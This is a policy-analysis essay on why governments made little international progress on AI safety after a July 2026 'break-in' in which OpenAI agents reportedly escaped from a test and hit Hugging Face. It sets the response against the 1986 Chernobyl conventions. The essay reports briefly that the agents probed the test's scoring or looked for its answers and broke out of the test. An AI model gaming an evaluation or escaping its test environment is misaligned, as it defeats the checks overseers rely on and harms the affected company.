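The US–China channel seems to have become less definite since September. According to Berkowitz, the White House had said that the two countries would create it. In November, Bessent spoke about testing models before release, keeping them under human control and reporting serious incidents directly, but did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, whose scope and operation were still unclear. The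 Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The White House accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

Guterres made his call at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The organisers had not set out to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) quotes him asking governments to "begin discussions" on a framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted the framework within a year, which would be around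 day 500, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The main request in the summit's document was for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

### Did anyone at the General Assembly use an existing draft?

AI was one of the main subjects when the UN General Assembly opened in September. By an internal UN count, almost two thirds of the leaders mentioned it in their speeches. Their proposals differed widely.

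| Who proposed it | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Guterres | A framework for assessing risks |
| Britain | Global principles |
| Türkiye | A UN convention |
| Singapore | A framework convention, with mandatory testing and incident reporting |
| Germany | Mandatory testing and incident reporting |
| Austria | A treaty or similar instrument on autonomous weapons |
| Finland, Norway and the other signatories | Possibly a new international institution |

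None of these proposals is known to use any of the seven treaty drafts that researchers and campaigners have written since 2023. Singapore's proposal has the same form as the framework convention that Duncan Cass-Beggs and others outlined in 2024, but there is no public sign that Singapore borrowed from it. The Finnish and Norwegian statement does not mention a draft. Officials may have read the drafts privately. Some of the drafts' ideas, such as capability thresholds and independent testing, were in circulation, and governments took up ideas of this kind.

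Even governments that signed the same statement wanted different things. Türkiye and Singapore, for example, proposed different kinds of convention. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, but he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. DCNews reads this as a reference to Trump.

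Autonomous weapons were a partial exception, because government experts in Geneva had been revising a shared text on them since 2024. At a forum in New York that September, ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. But this effort is much older than the break-in, and a treaty on weapons would not cover a company's agents escaping from a test.

ControlAI's British bill gained the most support of any prepared text that September. But its new supporters in Parliament were responding to an Anthropic engineer's resignation rather than to the break-in, and because the bill was national, they did not have to negotiate with another country.

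### How the response compares with 1986

In 1986 governments adopted two conventions 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion. The equivalent date in 2026 is 11 December, but the responses to Chernobyl and to the AI incidents had diverged long before then.

| Day | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board asks for two draft agreements | No international body is known to have asked for a draft |
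| 72 | Government experts are due to meet in two weeks | Leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution |
| 86 | The experts begin work | No treaty talks on advanced AI are known to have begun |
| 111 | The experts have finished, at the latest | The same |
| 135 | Finished drafts await the conference | Guterres asks governments to begin discussions |

By day 135, governments had adopted nothing in either 1986 or 2026. But in 1986 they had two finished drafts and a date for the conference, whereas in 2026 they were still being asked to start negotiating. The 1986 drafts were ready no more than about 86 days after the Board asked for them. At that pace, negotiators who started on 23 November 2026 would finish a comparable AI draft by mid-February 2027.

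The comparison with 1986 is a little unfair. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were involved, and METR's report came on day 46. People also knew much less about AI agents in 2026 than they did about reactor accidents in 1986. But these differences don't explain why nobody had started drafting by November.

Governments also had less time than after Chernobyl, which happened five months before the agency's annual conference. The break-in happened only ten weeks before the General Assembly opened, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that same July, was not due to meet again until 2027. Ten weeks might have been enough to put a prepared text before the assembled leaders, but without one they could do little more than make proposals.

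### Were the conditions for cooperation met?

Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions behind the response to the 2008 financial crisis: similar harm to all the major powers, agreement about what had gone wrong, existing institutions, and authority concentrated enough to act quickly. They published this in March 2026, so they could not have fitted the conditions to the events of that summer.

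The first condition was clearly not met. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and there is no sign that China suffered comparable damage. The Chinese government could reasonably see the break-in as an American company's failure. In 2008, by contrast, banks were in trouble in all the major economies at once, so their governments needed help from one another. AI agents could attack Chinese computers next time, but governments tend to respond more strongly to harm they have already suffered.

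No existing organisation was in a position to commission a treaty and adopt it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in 1986. The scientific panel could explain the incident, the Security Council could hear from the heads of AI companies, as it did on day 74, and institutes in the United States and Britain could test models. The capacity to respond to incidents is also very uneven. According to a UN official cited by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 response teams and low-income countries have six.

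People agreed more about what happened than about why. OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible, an outside group investigated them, and a UN panel described the case publicly. No government seems to have denied that it happened. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, whereas the Hindustan Times article on the UN panel says they were looking for the test's answers. People disagreed even more about what the case meant. The panel said traditional safeguards were "unravelling", while Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology had harmful elements to manage but opposed global rules that might stifle it.

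The facts may be harder to establish next time. Later in the year, a fault stopped flights across the United States for about four hours. Some commentators blamed a new AI air-traffic planning tool, while the transportation secretary blamed maintenance work on an old telephone line. A treaty triggered by an AI incident would require governments to settle such a dispute before they could act.

Nobody had concentrated authority over AI internationally. Trump had considerable influence over American companies and used it to get them to sign a voluntary accord. The condition of concentrated authority has a weakness, because such authority does not help a treaty if the person holding it opposes one. Central bankers in 2008 had emergency powers and also wanted to use them.

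So one condition was mostly met, one partly, and two not at all. On this evidence, Wilkinson and colleagues would have been right to predict a weak response. But the conditions were not fully met in 1986 either. Fallout from Chernobyl did far more damage in Europe than in the United States, and Soviet specialists gave their detailed account only after the experts had finished the draft conventions. Governments still agreed, partly because they asked little of one another. The conditions may therefore predict demanding reforms better than modest ones.

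The Chatham House paper also concludes from the WannaCry attack that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, because experts can take charge. This does not fit well with the paper's first lesson. If both large shared crises and small technical ones are supposed to help, almost any outcome can be explained afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in was narrow and technical, and several months later there was still no working international arrangement.

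### Was the shock too small?

The simplest explanation for the weak response is that the break-in did too little harm. There are no reports that it killed or injured anyone. WannaCry infected computers in 100 countries and cost an estimated $8 billion, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, but it led to very little international governance. That precedent gave little reason to expect a treaty after an attack on one company. DCNews points out that the leaders who signed the September statement did not ask for AI development to slow down or stop.

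The main evidence against this explanation is how much attention the incident received. Five days before the statement, Guterres had put "runaway artificial intelligence" first in a list of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). *Statement* (2026), by Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, describes how AI then dominated the opening week of the General Assembly. Other incidents and warnings from AI companies contributed to this attention, so it was not all due to the break-in.

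Birkland's theory says a focusing event can put an issue on the agenda, but adopting a policy is a further step. The shock was evidently large enough to prompt speeches, but perhaps not to make governments accept obligations that required any sacrifice. It is hard to say how much larger it would have had to be. Advocates of preparation can always explain a disappointing response by saying the crisis was too small, which would make their strategy impossible to test unless they say beforehand how large a shock they expect to be enough.

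### Was the lack of a usable text the problem?

A common draft would probably have helped at the General Assembly, where leaders faced several competing initiatives and had no single text to support. France had the Paris Call for AI Security, which Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. China was promoting a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers viewed as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Kingdon's warning that a window can close when no single alternative emerges seems to fit this case well.

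The existing drafts also did not match what governments wanted. The signatories of the September statement wanted testing and shared reporting of incidents, but most of the drafts are about limiting training, and none is mainly an agreement on incident reporting like the 1986 convention. A government that wanted such an agreement in September would have had to write most of it from scratch.

But a text would not have taken long to write. The experts' meeting in 1986 produced both conventions in less than four weeks. The 20 original signatories had nine weeks between the September statement and the Barbados summit, and they do not appear to have produced a draft. This suggests that the lack of a text was not the main obstacle.

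A prepared text would probably have been most useful to the United States and China. Fifty-five days after announcing that they wanted an incident channel, they had still not said clearly in public what it would cover. A notification form and threshold agreed beforehand might have given the two presidents something concrete to approve in Shenzhen. Drafting these would take less work than drafting a treaty, but so far nobody seems to have done it for them.

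### Did the main powers simply not want a treaty?

There is more direct evidence for this explanation than for any of the others. Aguirre reports that at the General Assembly Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and EconoTimes reports similar remarks in Shenzhen two months later. The break-in did not change the American position, at least in public. On 16 November the United States introduced new restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who see the restrictions as a test of the fragile détente.

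China's position is less clear. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July. In Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China did not join the September statement and was promoting its own organisation. It may want international rules it can help shape, or it may find it useful to support rules it expects the United States to reject.

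Reluctance extended well beyond the United States and China. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, argues that other governments should start without waiting for the two powers, although both will be indispensable in the long run. Besides the Gulf states, it names eight countries that could build momentum. Of these, only Germany and Singapore signed the September statement at its launch. Britain, France, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea did not.

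These governments may have thought that a treaty without the United States would be pointless, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American. They could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets without American consent, but they would risk losing access to the technology. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to sell their products. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers of AI models to be able to cut off access in an emergency.

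The US–China channel complicates this explanation, because both governments rejected or avoided a multilateral institution but were willing to discuss warning each other directly. Governments' resistance depends on the type of agreement. In 1986, similarly, the Soviet Union accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents but refused to discuss compensation. This suggests that modest bilateral texts should be prepared as well as ambitious global ones.

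### Is it too early to tell?

The 1986 conventions are an unusually demanding standard for speed. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board 199 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and governments adopted the main port security rules 15 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Compared with those two cases, an AI agreement in 2027 would not be especially late.

Several governments are still trying. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, after which Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in September that he would like both the G7 and the British presidency to take up the initiative. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Alex Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs American and Chinese support. A Chatham House paper he co-wrote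 nine months earlier had similarly described the two countries' refusal as the main barrier.

More time may not help, mainly because the period when a crisis makes governments willing to act is thought to be short. By November governments were again debating farm purchases, chips and tariffs, although AI was still on the agenda. But further incidents could renew the pressure, and each would be another opportunity to use a prepared text. A slow response to the July break-in might then prove to be the start of a much longer process, as with the guidelines that followed Three Mile Island.

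Of the four explanations, the reluctance of the main powers has the strongest support, particularly for any treaty that would restrict training. That reluctance survived partly because the shock was small. The lack of a text mattered less for a global treaty, because governments had time to write one, but it may well have slowed the US–China channel. This does not show that preparation fails once governments are willing, because the governments whose consent mattered most were still unwilling to accept a treaty.

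Guterres's deadline of November 2027 is a reasonable date for checking these judgements. If governments have commissioned a text by then, the slow start will look less important. If they are still exploring the idea of an institution, lack of time will no longer convincingly explain why they haven't commissioned a text.
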